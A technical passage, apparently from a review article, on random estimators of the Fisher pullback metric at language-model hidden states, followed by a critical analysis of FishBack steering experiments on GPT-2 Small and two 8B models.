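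In 37 per cent of runs, the second token never appears among the 100 samples, and the estimate is about a hundredth of the true trace. In another 37 per cent it appears once, and the estimate is exactly right. In the rest it appears at least twice, and the estimate is at least double the true value. Reducing the relative error to 10 per cent would take about 9,700 samples.

Uneven sampling can reduce this problem. It draws token $i$ with probability $r_i$ instead of $p_i$ and multiplies the token's outer product by $p_i/r_i$, which keeps the estimate unbiased. A good choice is $r_i$ proportional to $p_i\|w_i - \bar w\|^2$, which can be computed without any passes through the later layers. This choice removes the error entirely in the two-token case. In a real model, some error remains because the later layers stretch the tokens' gradients by different amounts.

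*On the Variance of the Fisher Information for Deep Learning* studies two estimators that come from equivalent definitions of Fisher information: the outer product and the Hessian of $-\log p(y)$. Both are unbiased, so they average to $G$ over sampled tokens. In the three-token example where the later layers curve, the top left entry for the three tokens is $-2$, 4 and 4 in the Hessian and 4, 1 and 1 in the outer product. Both average 2, but the Hessian entry has four times the variance. If the later layers are linear, however, the Hessian is the same for every token, so a single draw gives $G$ exactly. The outer product is usually more convenient, since it needs only first derivatives and never gives a negative length.

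### Why the observed token gives a different matrix

Researchers often skip the sampling and backpropagate the log-probability of the actual next token, which gives the empirical Fisher. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) defines the Fisher matrix using samples from the model's own distribution and argues that the empirical version is considerably less useful as a curvature matrix.

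To see what the empirical version measures, suppose that in real text the next token follows a distribution $q$ instead of the model's $p$. The average outer product is then

$$J^\top\left(\mathrm{Cov}_q(w) + (\bar w_q - \bar w)(\bar w_q - \bar w)^\top\right)J$$

where $\bar w_q$ is the average unembedding row under $q$. The first term uses the spread of real continuations in place of the spread of predicted ones, and the second adds the model's average error. The two matrices agree if $q = p$, but small differences in the probability of a rare token can matter a lot. If the second token in the example follows 2 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 1 per cent, the trace is 0.0197, twice the correct value. The KL divergence caused by a step depends only on the model's predictions, so it hasn't changed.

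Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that the empirical Fisher doesn't generally capture second-order information and that the conditions under which it approaches the true Fisher are unlikely to hold in practice. They study training, where the empirical Fisher is averaged over many examples. A single hidden state usually has only one observed token, so its empirical Fisher has rank one even if $G$ has many sensitive directions.

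### Probing the output distribution

A second estimator replaces the sampled token with a random combination of all tokens. It uses the matrix

$$S = \mathrm{diag}(\sqrt p) - p\sqrt p^{\,\top}$$

where $\sqrt p$ is the vector of square roots of the probabilities. Multiplying out gives

$$SS^\top = \mathrm{diag}(p) - 2pp^\top + p\,(\sqrt p^{\,\top}\sqrt p)\,p^\top = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top = F$$

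because the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm is as follows:

1. Draw a vector $\zeta$ of $V$ independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Compute $S\zeta = \sqrt p \odot \zeta - p\,(\sqrt p^{\,\top}\zeta)$, which takes a few operations per token.
3. Backpropagate it through the unembedding and the later layers to get $g = J^\top W^\top S\zeta$.
4. Repeat $m$ times and average $gg^\top$.

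The covariance of $S\zeta$ is $F$, so the average of $gg^\top$ is $J^\top W^\top F W J = G$. Each probe takes one backward pass, the same as a sampled token, but every token contributes to every probe.

If the entries of $\zeta$ are Gaussian, $g$ is itself a Gaussian vector with covariance $G$, and the errors follow directly. For any direction $v$ with positive length, $(v^\top g)^2$ is $v^\top G v$ times the square of a standard Gaussian variable, which has variance 2. The relative error is therefore $\sqrt{2/m}$ whatever the prediction looks like, or 14 per cent for 100 probes. In the eigenvector coordinates of $G$, the squared length of $g$ is $\sum_i \lambda_i \xi_i^2$, where the $\xi_i$ are independent standard Gaussians. Its mean is $\sum_i\lambda_i$ and its variance is $2\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, so the relative error of the trace is

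$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{m\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m\,\mathrm{PR}(G)}}$$

where $\mathrm{PR}(G)$ is the participation ratio. A spectrum spread over many directions makes the trace easier to estimate, because errors along different directions partly cancel.

We can also set each entry of $\zeta$ to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The table gives the relative error in the trace for 100 draws of each kind with two tokens.

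| Probability of the likelier token | Sampled tokens | Gaussian probes | Random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 14% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 14% | 2% |
| 0.999 | 316% | 14% | 0.6% |

Token sampling is exact when the two tokens are equally likely, because both gradients then have the same length. It becomes useless as the model grows more confident, while random signs do best when the model is confident. With a larger vocabulary, the advantage of random signs depends on the distribution of the probability and the unembedding rows, but their variance never exceeds the variance of Gaussian probes.

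Estimating the whole matrix is harder than estimating its trace. With $m$ Gaussian probes, the root-mean-square error relative to $G$, measured in Frobenius norm, is $\sqrt{(1 + \mathrm{PR}(G))/m}$. Here a higher participation ratio increases the error, because there are more directions to estimate. The participation ratios found earlier for GPT-2 Small give the following errors with 100 probes.

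| Layer | Participation ratio | Error in the trace | Error in the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5.8% | 26% |
| 6 | 9 | 4.7% | 32% |
| 9 | 33 | 2.5% | 58% |
| 11 | 30 | 2.6% | 56% |

Sampling error also makes the spectrum look more concentrated than it is. An average of 100 outer products has rank at most 100, and its squared Frobenius norm is too large on average, so a true participation ratio of 33 would come out at around 25. Comparing different probes avoids this bias, because the expected value of $(g^\top g')^2$ is exactly $\|G\|_F^2$ when $g$ and $g'$ are independent. One can therefore estimate the participation ratio by dividing the squared trace by the average of $(g^\top g')^2$ over all pairs of distinct probes.

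### Hutchinson's estimator

Hutchinson's estimator probes the hidden state with a random vector $x$, whose $d$ entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. One forward product gives the logit changes $WJx$, and their variance is $x^\top G x$. Averaging this over probes estimates the trace, because $\mathbb{E}[x^\top G x] = \mathrm{tr}(G\,\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]) = \mathrm{tr}\,G$.

With Gaussian entries, the sum over eigenvectors is the same as before, so the relative error is again $\sqrt{2/(m\,\mathrm{PR}(G))}$. With random signs, the variance of one probe is

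$$2\Big(\|G\|_F^2 - \sum_i G_{ii}^2\Big)$$

Random signs therefore give the exact trace if $G$ is diagonal. They help little if each sensitive direction is spread over thousands of coordinates, because the diagonal entries then contribute little to the Frobenius norm.

For one position, the choice between hidden-state and output-space probes depends mainly on whether forward or backward products run faster. Output-space probes have an advantage for estimating the tokenwise scores of Mudarisov and colleagues, which are the traces of the blocks for individual positions. One backward pass gives a gradient at every position, and the squared length of each gradient is an unbiased estimate of that position's score. A hidden-state probe must perturb one position at a time to avoid mixing the effects of different positions.

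Hutchinson's method also has a version for the diagonal. With random signs, the average of $x \odot (Gx)$ is the diagonal of $G$, because

$$x_i (Gx)_i = G_{ii} + \sum_{j\ne i} G_{ij}\,x_i x_j$$

and the terms in the sum average to zero. They also determine the variance, which is $\sum_{j\ne i}G_{ij}^2$ for one probe. This is a serious problem for a metric with few sensitive directions. If $G$ has one such direction, spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, every off-diagonal entry is as large as the diagonal ones. The relative error for one entry is then about $64/\sqrt m$, or 640 per cent for 100 probes.

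Squaring the entries of an output-space probe works much better. The $i$-th entry has variance $G_{ii}$, so averaging the squares over $m$ Gaussian probes estimates every positive diagonal entry with a relative error of $\sqrt{2/m}$, or 14 per cent for 100 probes. Each probe takes only a backward pass, while computing $Gx$ also takes a forward pass.

Researchers have studied the diagonal of the Fisher matrix more for model parameters, where the full matrix is far too large to store. In *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, Soen and Sun (2024) bound the variance of two popular random estimators of this diagonal. The diagonal is less useful at a hidden state, because rotating the residual stream changes the diagonal but not the eigenvalues.

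### Finding the leading directions

The trace and the diagonal don't show which directions are sensitive. Wang and colleagues find those directions in their 8B models using a randomised decomposition from *Finding Structure with Randomness* (Halko, Martinsson and Tropp, 2011). Multiplying a random vector by $G$ scales its component along each eigenvector by the eigenvalue, so the result lies mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A few dozen such products usually span most of the leading subspace.

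Wang and colleagues aim for 50 directions and use 20 extra vectors as a safety margin:

1. Draw a $d \times 70$ matrix $\Omega$ of Gaussian numbers.
2. Compute $Y = G\Omega$, which takes 70 products with $G$.
3. Find an orthonormal basis $Q$ for the columns of $Y$.
4. Compute $GQ$, which takes another 70 products, and form the $70 \times 70$ matrix $T = Q^\top G Q$.
5. Find the eigenvectors of $T$, multiply them by $Q$ to get directions in the hidden space, and keep the leading 50.

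These 140 products account for the 420 passes counted earlier, 280 forward and 140 backward. The entry of $T$ for two basis vectors $q_j$ and $q_k$ is the covariance, under the current prediction, between the logit changes $WJq_j$ and $WJq_k$. Step 4 therefore needs only forward products, which removes half of the backward passes and reduces the total from 420 passes to 350. Storing the 70 vectors $Jq_j$ also allows $T$ to be updated for a new prediction with the same frozen Jacobian, without further forward products.

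Output-space probes could replace $G\Omega$ in step 2 and save its forward passes, but the basis would be less accurate. An output-space probe scales the component along each eigenvector by the square root of the eigenvalue, while $G\Omega$ scales it by the eigenvalue itself. A direction with a hundredth of the leading eigenvalue then appears at a tenth of the leading direction's size instead of a hundredth, so directions with small eigenvalues contaminate the basis more.

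For Gaussian test vectors, a standard bound on the error of this method is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|G - QQ^\top G\|_F \le \sqrt{1 + \frac{r}{o-1}}\;\Big(\sum_{i>r}\lambda_i^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

where $r$ is the target rank and $o$ the number of extra vectors. With $r = 50$ and $o = 20$, the average error is at most 1.9 times that of the best possible rank-50 approximation.

The bound squares the eigenvalues, so a long tail of small ones has little effect on it. Suppose $G$ has one eigenvalue of 1 and 4,000 eigenvalues of 0.001. The best 50 directions reproduce $G$ to within about 6 per cent in Frobenius norm but miss about 80 per cent of the trace.

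The Lanczos method starts from one random vector and multiplies by $G$ repeatedly, making each new vector perpendicular to the previous ones. The eigenvalues of a small tridiagonal matrix built in the process approximate those of $G$, with the largest and smallest converging first. Lanczos often needs fewer products than the randomised method for the same accuracy, but each product depends on the one before, so the products can't run as a batch. In low precision, the vectors gradually stop being perpendicular, which can produce false copies of the leading eigenvalues unless the program corrects for it.

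Stochastic Lanczos quadrature runs the Lanczos method from several random starting vectors to estimate sums over the whole spectrum. It would suit the entropy effective rank, which depends only on the trace and $\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$. It could therefore show whether the effective ranks reported for the 8B models remain in single digits when directions outside the retained subspace are included.

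### Measuring what a low-rank approximation misses

The most direct check on a low-rank approximation is the share of the trace it captures. This share can be estimated by comparing the sum of the retained eigenvalues with Hutchinson's estimate of the trace, but the sampling error may be larger than the part of the trace that the approximation misses. This matters for the rank-allocation rule of Mudarisov and colleagues, which keeps just enough directions at each layer for the discarded eigenvalues to make up at most a share $\tau$ of the trace. Their smallest $\tau$ is 1 per cent, so a trace estimate with a 3 per cent error can't show whether a given rank meets that threshold.

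The Hutch++ estimator avoids the problem by sampling only what the subspace misses. With $Q_\perp = I - QQ^\top$, the trace splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{tr}\,G = \mathrm{tr}(Q^\top G Q) + \mathrm{tr}(Q_\perp G\, Q_\perp)$$

The forward products $Jq_j$ give the first part. For the second, one draws a random vector $x$, removes its component in the subspace, and uses the remainder as the probe in Hutchinson's estimator. Removing that component eliminates almost all the variance due to the leading eigenvalues, which would otherwise cause most of the total.

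In the example with 4,000 small eigenvalues, ordinary Hutchinson sampling with 100 Gaussian probes has a relative error of 2.8 per cent. If $Q$ contains the leading direction, the error with 100 probes falls below 0.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues already compute a suitable $Q$ for every case, so estimating how much of the metric lies outside $Q$ would take 100 more forward products, or 200 forward passes with their finite differences.

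### Truncation along the eigenvectors of the output Fisher matrix

One can also avoid randomness by splitting the output Fisher matrix into its eigenvectors. If $H = \sum_i \mu_i u_i u_i^\top$, then

$$\mathrm{tr}\,G = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mu_i\,\|J^\top u_i\|^2$$

Each term takes one backward pass, starting from $u_i$ at the final representation. The eigenvectors depend only on $p$ and $W$, so finding them requires no passes through the later layers. *Jacobian Scopes* derives this decomposition for input embeddings and keeps only the first term. The paper reports that this truncation loses little faithfulness in practice.

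In the three-token example with linear later layers, $H$ has eigenvalues $1/3$ and $1/9$. The two terms of the sum are 1.50 and 0.50, so one backward pass recovers three quarters of the trace.

Truncation gives the same estimate of the trace on every run, but the estimate is biased downwards because every omitted term is positive or zero. The largest eigenvalues may not give the largest terms, because the later layers can amplify a direction to which the softmax is only slightly sensitive. If $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0.1$, but the squared lengths of $J^\top u_1$ and $J^\top u_2$ are 1 and 100, the first term is only 9 per cent of the trace. The omitted share may also vary between positions and change their ranking.

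After computing the leading $r$ terms exactly, one can estimate the omitted terms with output-space probes. One draws $W^\top S\zeta$ as before, removes its components along $u_1,\dots,u_r$, and backpropagates the remainder. Adding the average squared length of the resulting gradients to the trace of the exact terms makes the trace estimate unbiased again, and only the omitted terms contribute sampling error. This should work well for the verb contexts of Wang and colleagues, where three tokens share most of the probability and two eigenvectors may account for most of $H$.

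### FisherSketch

*The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) applies random probes to a related matrix that is far too large to store, the empirical Fisher of the unembedding weights. Sweeney compares tasks by this Fisher matrix to choose which existing dataset to fine-tune a model on before using it for a new task. For a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, even the part of the matrix that describes the prediction errors would take about 61 GiB per task.

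For one training example, the gradient with respect to the head's weights is the outer product of the vector $a$ that enters the head and the error $e$, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the observed token. The Frobenius inner product of two tasks' Fisher matrices is therefore

$$\langle \mathcal F_1, \mathcal F_2\rangle = \mathbb{E}\left[(a^\top a')^2 (e^\top e')^2\right]$$

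where $(a, e)$ comes from the first task and $(a', e')$ from the second. FisherSketch estimates this with four random sign vectors, two of the same length as $a$ ($b_1$ and $b_2$) and two of the same length as $e$ ($c_1$ and $c_2$). For every example it computes the single number

$$(b_1^\top a)\,(b_2^\top a)\,(c_1^\top e)\,(c_2^\top e)$$

and averages it over the task. If two tasks use the same signs, the product of their averages is an unbiased estimate of the inner product. Repeating this with 4,096 sets of signs gives a 16 KB signature for each task, and the variance falls in proportion to the number of sets. For the long error vectors, Sweeney replaces independent signs with a fast structured transform, which keeps the mean correct but makes the coordinates dependent.

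He checked the sketch against exact values on 20 fine-tuned image classifiers. The rank correlation was 0.97 for the inner products but 0.79 for the cosines between Fisher matrices, because dividing by estimated norms adds noise.

On Llama-3.1-8B, he tested how often each method picked the best source among 24 candidates for 100 text domains. FisherSketch succeeded 45.7 per cent of the time, comparing activations alone 46.3 per cent, and comparing errors alone 41.3 per cent, against 4.2 per cent for random choice. In a second test, tasks shared the same prompt and differed only in the answer words, such as "Yes" and "No" or "True" and "False". The activations were therefore identical, and comparing them did no better than chance, at 20 per cent. FisherSketch reached 66.7 per cent and the errors alone 72.2 per cent. FisherSketch was not the most accurate method in either test, but both it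 and the errors alone stayed within six percentage points of the best result each time.

The inner-product formula also applies to hidden states. For two contexts with output-space probes $g$ and $g'$, the average of $(g^\top g')^2$ is the inner product of their metrics, which measures how similar their sensitive directions are. The memory savings matter less here, because one metric for a 4,096-dimensional state takes only 67 MB. But the metrics for 100,000 contexts would take 6.7 TB, while 16 KB signatures would take 1.6 GB.

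A signature is a poor substitute for $G$ in other calculations. It gives an estimate of the length of a step $v$, but the error is roughly $\|v\|^2\|G\|_F/\sqrt m$ for directions outside the leading ones. With 4,096 coordinates and a participation ratio of 6, this error is about 26 times the average value for a random direction. Sweeney's labels also come from the data, so adapting the method to the pullback metric would mean replacing them with sampled tokens or output-space probes.

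### Choosing an estimator

A single forward product gives the exact length of a given step, so no sampling is needed. For other quantities, the best choice depends on the spectrum and the number of positions involved. The errors in the table are for Gaussian probes.

| Quantity | Estimator | Passes | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace at one position | Hutchinson | $m$ forward | $\sqrt{2/(m\,\mathrm{PR})}$ |
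| Traces at all positions | Output-space probes | $m$ backward | $\sqrt{2/(m\,\mathrm{PR})}$, with each position's own ratio |
| Diagonal | Squared output-space probes | $m$ backward | $\sqrt{2/m}$ per entry |
| Leading directions | Randomised decomposition or Lanczos | a few per direction | depends on how fast the spectrum falls |
| Trace outside a known subspace | Hutchinson on the remainder | $m$ forward | $\sqrt{2/(m\,\mathrm{PR})}$, with the remainder's ratio |
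| Whole matrix | Output-space probes | $m$ backward | $\sqrt{(1+\mathrm{PR})/m}$ in Frobenius norm |

Sampling is rarely worthwhile for estimating the whole matrix. At a participation ratio of 33, reducing the error to 10 per cent takes 3,400 backward passes, while 4,096 passes give the exact Jacobian.

### Averaging over contexts

All of these methods estimate $G$ at one hidden state. Averaging over contexts as well, to reduce noise, changes the quantity. The averaged metric $\bar G$ gives the mean KL divergence when one adds the same step $\delta$ in every context:

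$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{contexts}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\right] \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top \bar G\,\delta$$

This matrix is suitable for choosing one steering vector to use everywhere, or one set of directions to remove from a layer. It is unsuitable for editing a particular state, because a direction that has little effect on the output on average may have a large effect there. Contexts where the next-token distribution is uncertain also dominate the average. In the two-token case, a context with equal probabilities has 25 times the trace of one with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01.

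Researchers typically estimate the diagonal of the Fisher matrix of a model's parameters by averaging squared sampled gradients over a few hundred or thousand examples (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025, *Fishers for Free?*). The average is the quantity of interest because every example uses the same parameters. But each context has its own hidden state, so averaging the pullback metric over contexts doesn't give the metric for any single context.

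When $\bar G$ is the goal, it is better to use many contexts with few probes each. Let $B$ be the variance of the trace between contexts and $P$ the average variance of one probe within a context. With $n$ contexts and $m$ probes in each, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{B}{n} + \frac{P}{nm}$$

For a fixed total of $nm$ probes, this is smallest with one probe per context. Each context needs its own forward pass, so using a few probes per context may be more efficient in practice. But adding probes to a context does not reduce the first term.

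## Tests of the metric in steering, attribution and compression

Computing with $G$ takes more work than simpler methods such as following a gradient or reading attention weights, so it is worth doing only where it gives better results. Three preprints from 2026 make this comparison, one for steering, one for attribution and one for several kinds of compression.

### The least-cost steering direction

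Most steering methods add a fixed vector to a hidden state to make the model more likely to express some concept. Wang and colleagues instead look for the step that changes the concept by a given amount while changing the prediction as little as possible. Their method, FishBack, represents a concept by a direction $\beta$ in the space of final representations, so the concept score is $\beta^\top\lambda$. The Jacobian turns $\beta$ into a direction at the middle layer:

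$$q = J^\top\beta$$

This is the gradient of the score with respect to the hidden state, so a small step $\delta$ changes the score by about $q^\top\delta$. To change it by $\rho$ with the smallest KL divergence, one solves

$$\min_\delta\; \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad q^\top\delta = \rho$$

At the minimum, the gradient of the quadratic form is parallel to $q$, so $G\delta = \nu q$ for some number $\nu$. If $q$ has no component in the null directions, choosing $\nu$ to satisfy the constraint gives

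$$\delta^\star = \frac{\rho}{q^\top G^\dagger q}\,G^\dagger q$$

With the identity matrix in place of $G$, the solution is a step along $q$ itself.

In the three-token example with linear later layers, let the concept be the log-odds of the first token against the third, so that $q = (3, 0)$. The Euclidean solution raises the log-odds by 0.3 with the step $(0.1,\,0)$, which has a predicted KL divergence of 0.0100 nats. The solution with $G$ achieves the same increase with the step $(0.1,\,1.5)$, which has a predicted KL divergence of 0.0075 nats. This step is 15 times as long, but the extra movement raises the second token's logit by only 0.15. This keeps the second token's probability near one third, so almost all the probability the first token gains comes from the third.

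The predicted divergence of the Euclidean step, divided by that of the best step, is

$$\frac{(q^\top G q)(q^\top G^\dagger q)}{\|q\|^4} \ge 1$$

It equals 1 only if $q$ is an eigenvector of $G$. Wang and colleagues argue that three concepts are enough for their experiments because this inequality holds for any concept. They acknowledge that the inequality doesn't show whether the advantage persists at practical step sizes or whether it reduces side effects. Three closely related concepts provide limited evidence on either question.

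### The step that FishBack takes

FishBack doesn't apply the solved direction as it stands. When $G$ is ill-conditioned, that direction can be almost perpendicular to $q$, and reaching the target would then take impractically large steps. Wang and colleagues therefore fix the share of each step that points along $q$. If $\hat q$ is the unit vector along $q$ and $\delta_\perp$ is the part of the regularised solution perpendicular to it, they apply

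$$\delta = c\,\hat q + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;\frac{\delta_\perp}{\|\delta_\perp\|}$$

with $c = 0.3$ for GPT-2 Small and $c = 0.5$ for the 8B models. The metric determines the direction of the sideways part but not its length.

The applied step therefore generally does not minimize the predicted KL divergence. In the three-token example, $c = 0.3$ gives the step $(0.1,\,0.32)$, with a predicted KL divergence of 0.0091 nats. This step achieves a little over a third of the possible reduction.

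The size of the loss follows from the paper's identity that the excess cost of a step is half the squared length, under $G$, of its difference from the optimum. If a step has the right component along $q$ but a sideways component $s$ times the optimal one, its excess cost is $(s-1)^2$ times that of the Euclidean step. The step is Euclidean at $s = 0$, optimal at $s = 1$, and worse than the Euclidean step beyond $s = 2$.

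### How the steering experiments work

The first version of the paper tested only GPT-2 Small, and the revised version added Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The three concepts are verb inflections: the third-person singular ("run" to "runs"), the progressive ("running") and the past tense ("ran"). The contexts come from C4, a collection of web text. Wang and colleagues applied the selection rule described earlier, which requires verb forms to account for at least 0.7 of the next-token probability. Fewer than 1% of the sequences they scanned qualified. For each concept and layer, they used 100 contexts on Qwen3-8B and 50 on each of the other two.

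The measure of progress was the probability of the inflected forms divided by the combined probability of the base and inflected forms. Each method had target ratios of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. When a step overshot a target, a bisection search between that step and the previous one found the point that matched the target. The methods could then be compared at equal concept change by their off-target KL, which is the KL divergence over the remaining tokens after their probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

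Off-target KL is related to the quantity that $G$ approximates, but the two are not the same. Let $m_0$ be the initial combined probability of the concept tokens. If the odds between the two forms are always the same for every verb, the total divergence splits into four parts:

$$\mathrm{KL} = m_0\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{form}} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{mass}} + m_0\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{verb}} + (1-m_0)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{off}}$$

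The target fixes the first part, which measures the shift between base and inflected forms. The second part measures the change in the total probability of the concept tokens, and the third measures the change in how that probability is distributed among the verbs. Minimising the total therefore minimises the sum of the last three parts, not off-target KL alone.

Wang and colleagues argue that off-target KL dominates because concept tokens hold little of the probability in their contexts. Their selection rule contradicts this, because it requires the concept tokens' probability $m_0$ to be at least 0.7, which limits the weight on off-target KL to 0.3. At $m_0 = 0.9$, an off-target KL of 0.5 nats adds 0.05 nats to the total.

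This makes the experiments more informative, since the theory doesn't guarantee their outcome. It also limits what they measure. Off-target KL describes tokens that together had at most 30 per cent of the probability before steering, and rescaling can make a small change among them look large.

### Steering results

Of the five baselines, CAA (Contrastive Activation Addition) uses the difference between the average activations for two sets of examples as its steering vector, and ActAdd uses the difference for a single pair of prompts. ITI (Inference-Time Intervention) finds its vectors with probes on individual attention heads, ReFT trains a small edit to the hidden state, and Representation Surgery fits an affine transformation.

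The Euclidean ablation is the simplest substitute for the metric. It runs FishBack's procedure with the same $q$ but leaves out the sideways part of each step. The table gives the median of each method's off-target KL divided by FishBack's, so values above 1 favour FishBack. The 8B columns cover only the early and middle layers.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
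| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Euclidean ablation | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best baseline in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

FishBack had lower off-target KL than the Euclidean ablation in 80 per cent of comparisons on GPT-2 Small, 70 per cent on Llama-3-8B and 87 per cent on Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that the metric itself helps. The other rows don't isolate the metric's effect, because those baselines only change the size of a fixed edit, so they also differ from FishBack in how they choose a direction and how many steps they take.

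The last row compares FishBack with the best baseline in each case, which nobody could know in advance. FishBack still won about two thirds of these comparisons, but individual results varied widely. Against CAA on GPT-2 Small, the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.81 to 3.03, and FishBack lost 31 per cent of the comparisons.

The evaluation scores every method by a divergence closely related to KL divergence, which favours a method built on KL over baselines that don't minimise any such quantity. The comparison also covers only the next token, so it would miss an edit that barely affects that token but changes the rest of the sentence. The experiments don't measure the fluency or accuracy of generated text, or the behaviours for which people usually steer models, such as truthfulness and refusal.

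### Cases that never reached the target

Comparing two methods at matched concept change excludes cases where either one misses the target. The table shows the percentage of targets reached for four of the methods, pooled over concepts.

| Model | Layer | FishBack | Euclidean | CAA | ActAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 | 12.7 |
| | 6 | 100 | 100 | 85.2 | 14.8 |
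| | 9 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 73.8 |
| | 11 | 91.2 | 100 | 100 | 96.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 56.3 | 28.6 |
| | 16 | 100 | 99.8 | 62.4 | 41.9 |
| | 24 | 99.7 | 100 | 87.1 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 75.2 | 36.3 | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| | 18 | 67.9 | 22.7 | 51.7 | 48.6 |
| | 27 | 68.5 | 23.3 | 54.3 | 46.0 |

FishBack and its Euclidean version reached nearly all targets on the first two models, except at GPT-2's deepest layer, where FishBack reached fewer. On Llama-3-8B, both did much better than the fixed vectors. This advantage probably comes from recomputing the gradient at every step rather than from the metric, since the Euclidean version shares it.

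On Qwen3-8B, unlike on the other models, the Euclidean version missed most targets, so the ratio of 2.45 describes a minority of cases. Wang and colleagues attribute the misses to slow progress along the concept within the 30 steps, and conclude that the geometric part of FishBack's step contributes to progress on this model. But that part is perpendicular to $q$, so it can't contribute to first order. The difference must come from the curvature of the later layers or from the search that sets each method's step size.

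### Why the advantage disappears in the later layers

At about three quarters of the depth of the 8B models, FishBack no longer had a significant advantage over the Euclidean version. The table shows the number of comparisons, with baselines and ablation combined, in which FishBack was significantly better after correction for multiple testing, and the median cosine between $q$ and the solved direction. The last column gives an estimate, based on this cosine, of $s$ in the earlier formula, which is the length of FishBack's sideways part relative to the solved one.

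| Model | Layer | Significant comparisons | Cosine with $q$ | Relative sideways part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 10 of 16 | 0.13 | 0.4 |
| | 6 | 14 of 16 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| | 9 | 16 of 18 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| | 11 | 18 of 18 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 15 of 17 | 0.71 | 1.7 |
| | 16 | 10 of 18 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| | 24 | 1 of 18 | 0.82 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 15 of 18 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| | 18 | 18 of 18 | 0.76 | 2.0 |
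| | 27 | 2 of 18 | 0.87 | 3.1 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the metric's falling condition number $\kappa$, which limits how much any correction can gain. The Euclidean step's cost ratio is at most $(\kappa+1)^2/4\kappa$. But at layer 24 of Llama-3-8B, $\kappa$ is about 3,900, which allows a ratio of nearly 1,000. This $\kappa$ is also almost the same as at layer 16, where FishBack was significantly better in ten of 18 comparisons.

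As further evidence, the researchers measured how strongly the output Fisher matrix responds to a step along $q$. At the deepest layers of the 8B models, this quantity predicted which cases gained most, with rank correlations of 0.50 on Llama-3-8B and 0.62 on Qwen3-8B. At the deepest layer of GPT-2 Small, the correlation was $-0.41$ on 28 cases, a result they describe as unexplained.

Judging by the last column, the fixed cosine may be another cause. The solved directions in the 8B models already had cosines above 0.5 with $q$, so fixing the cosine at 0.5 turned the step further from $q$. The advantage disappeared at the two layers where the sideways part was most oversized, at 2.5 and 3.1 times the solved length. If the solved direction were the true optimum, a factor above 2 would make the step worse than the Euclidean one.

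This is only suggestive, because the calculation uses median cosines and total KL. The ridge also pulls the solved direction towards $q$, so the true optimum may have a longer sideways part. And FishBack did well at Qwen3-8B's layer 18 despite a factor of 2.0. Applying the solved direction unchanged wherever its cosine exceeds 0.5 would test the explanation directly.

### The output Fisher matrix without the Jacobian

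Using the output Fisher matrix $H$ at the middle layer, as if no layers followed, takes less compute than using $G$. Park and colleagues derived their steering method with $H$ for the final representation, where no Jacobian is needed. Wang and colleagues tested $H$ at the middle layers with the same $q$, so the concept direction still includes the Jacobian but the metric does not. The table gives the median off-target KL with $H$ divided by that with $G$, first for cases where both versions reached all four targets, then for cases where both reached at least the target being compared.

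| Model | Layer | All four targets | Cases | Single target | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 1.35 | 108 | – | – |
| | 6 | 1.62 | 121 | – | – |
| | 9 | 2.72 | 109 | – | – |
| | 11 | 2.60 | 86 | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 0.98 | 18 | 1.11 | 146 |
| | 16 | 1.16 | 5 | 2.60 | 135 |
| | 24 | 1.33 | 5 | 2.98 | 81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 1.41 | 22 | 1.52 | 169 |
| | 18 | 1.98 | 12 | 1.91 | 105 |
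| | 27 | 3.56 | 13 | 2.45 | 138 |

The results favour $G$ on GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B, where the difference is significant at every layer in the four-target comparison. The Llama-3-8B results are inconclusive because two of the three four-target groups contain only five cases, and only three of 36 combinations of layer, concept and target were significant in the larger single-target groups. Wang and colleagues write that $G$ did better in every cell they measured, but their figure for layer 8 is 0.98.

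The groups are small because the version with $H$ reached its targets only 22 to 37 per cent of the time on Llama-3-8B and 13 to 20 per cent on Qwen3-8B. The paper doesn't explain these low rates, but it attributes the higher off-target KL to $H$ barely changing the direction in the 8B models. At the early and middle layers, the solution with $H$ had a median cosine of about 0.95 with the Euclidean direction $q$.

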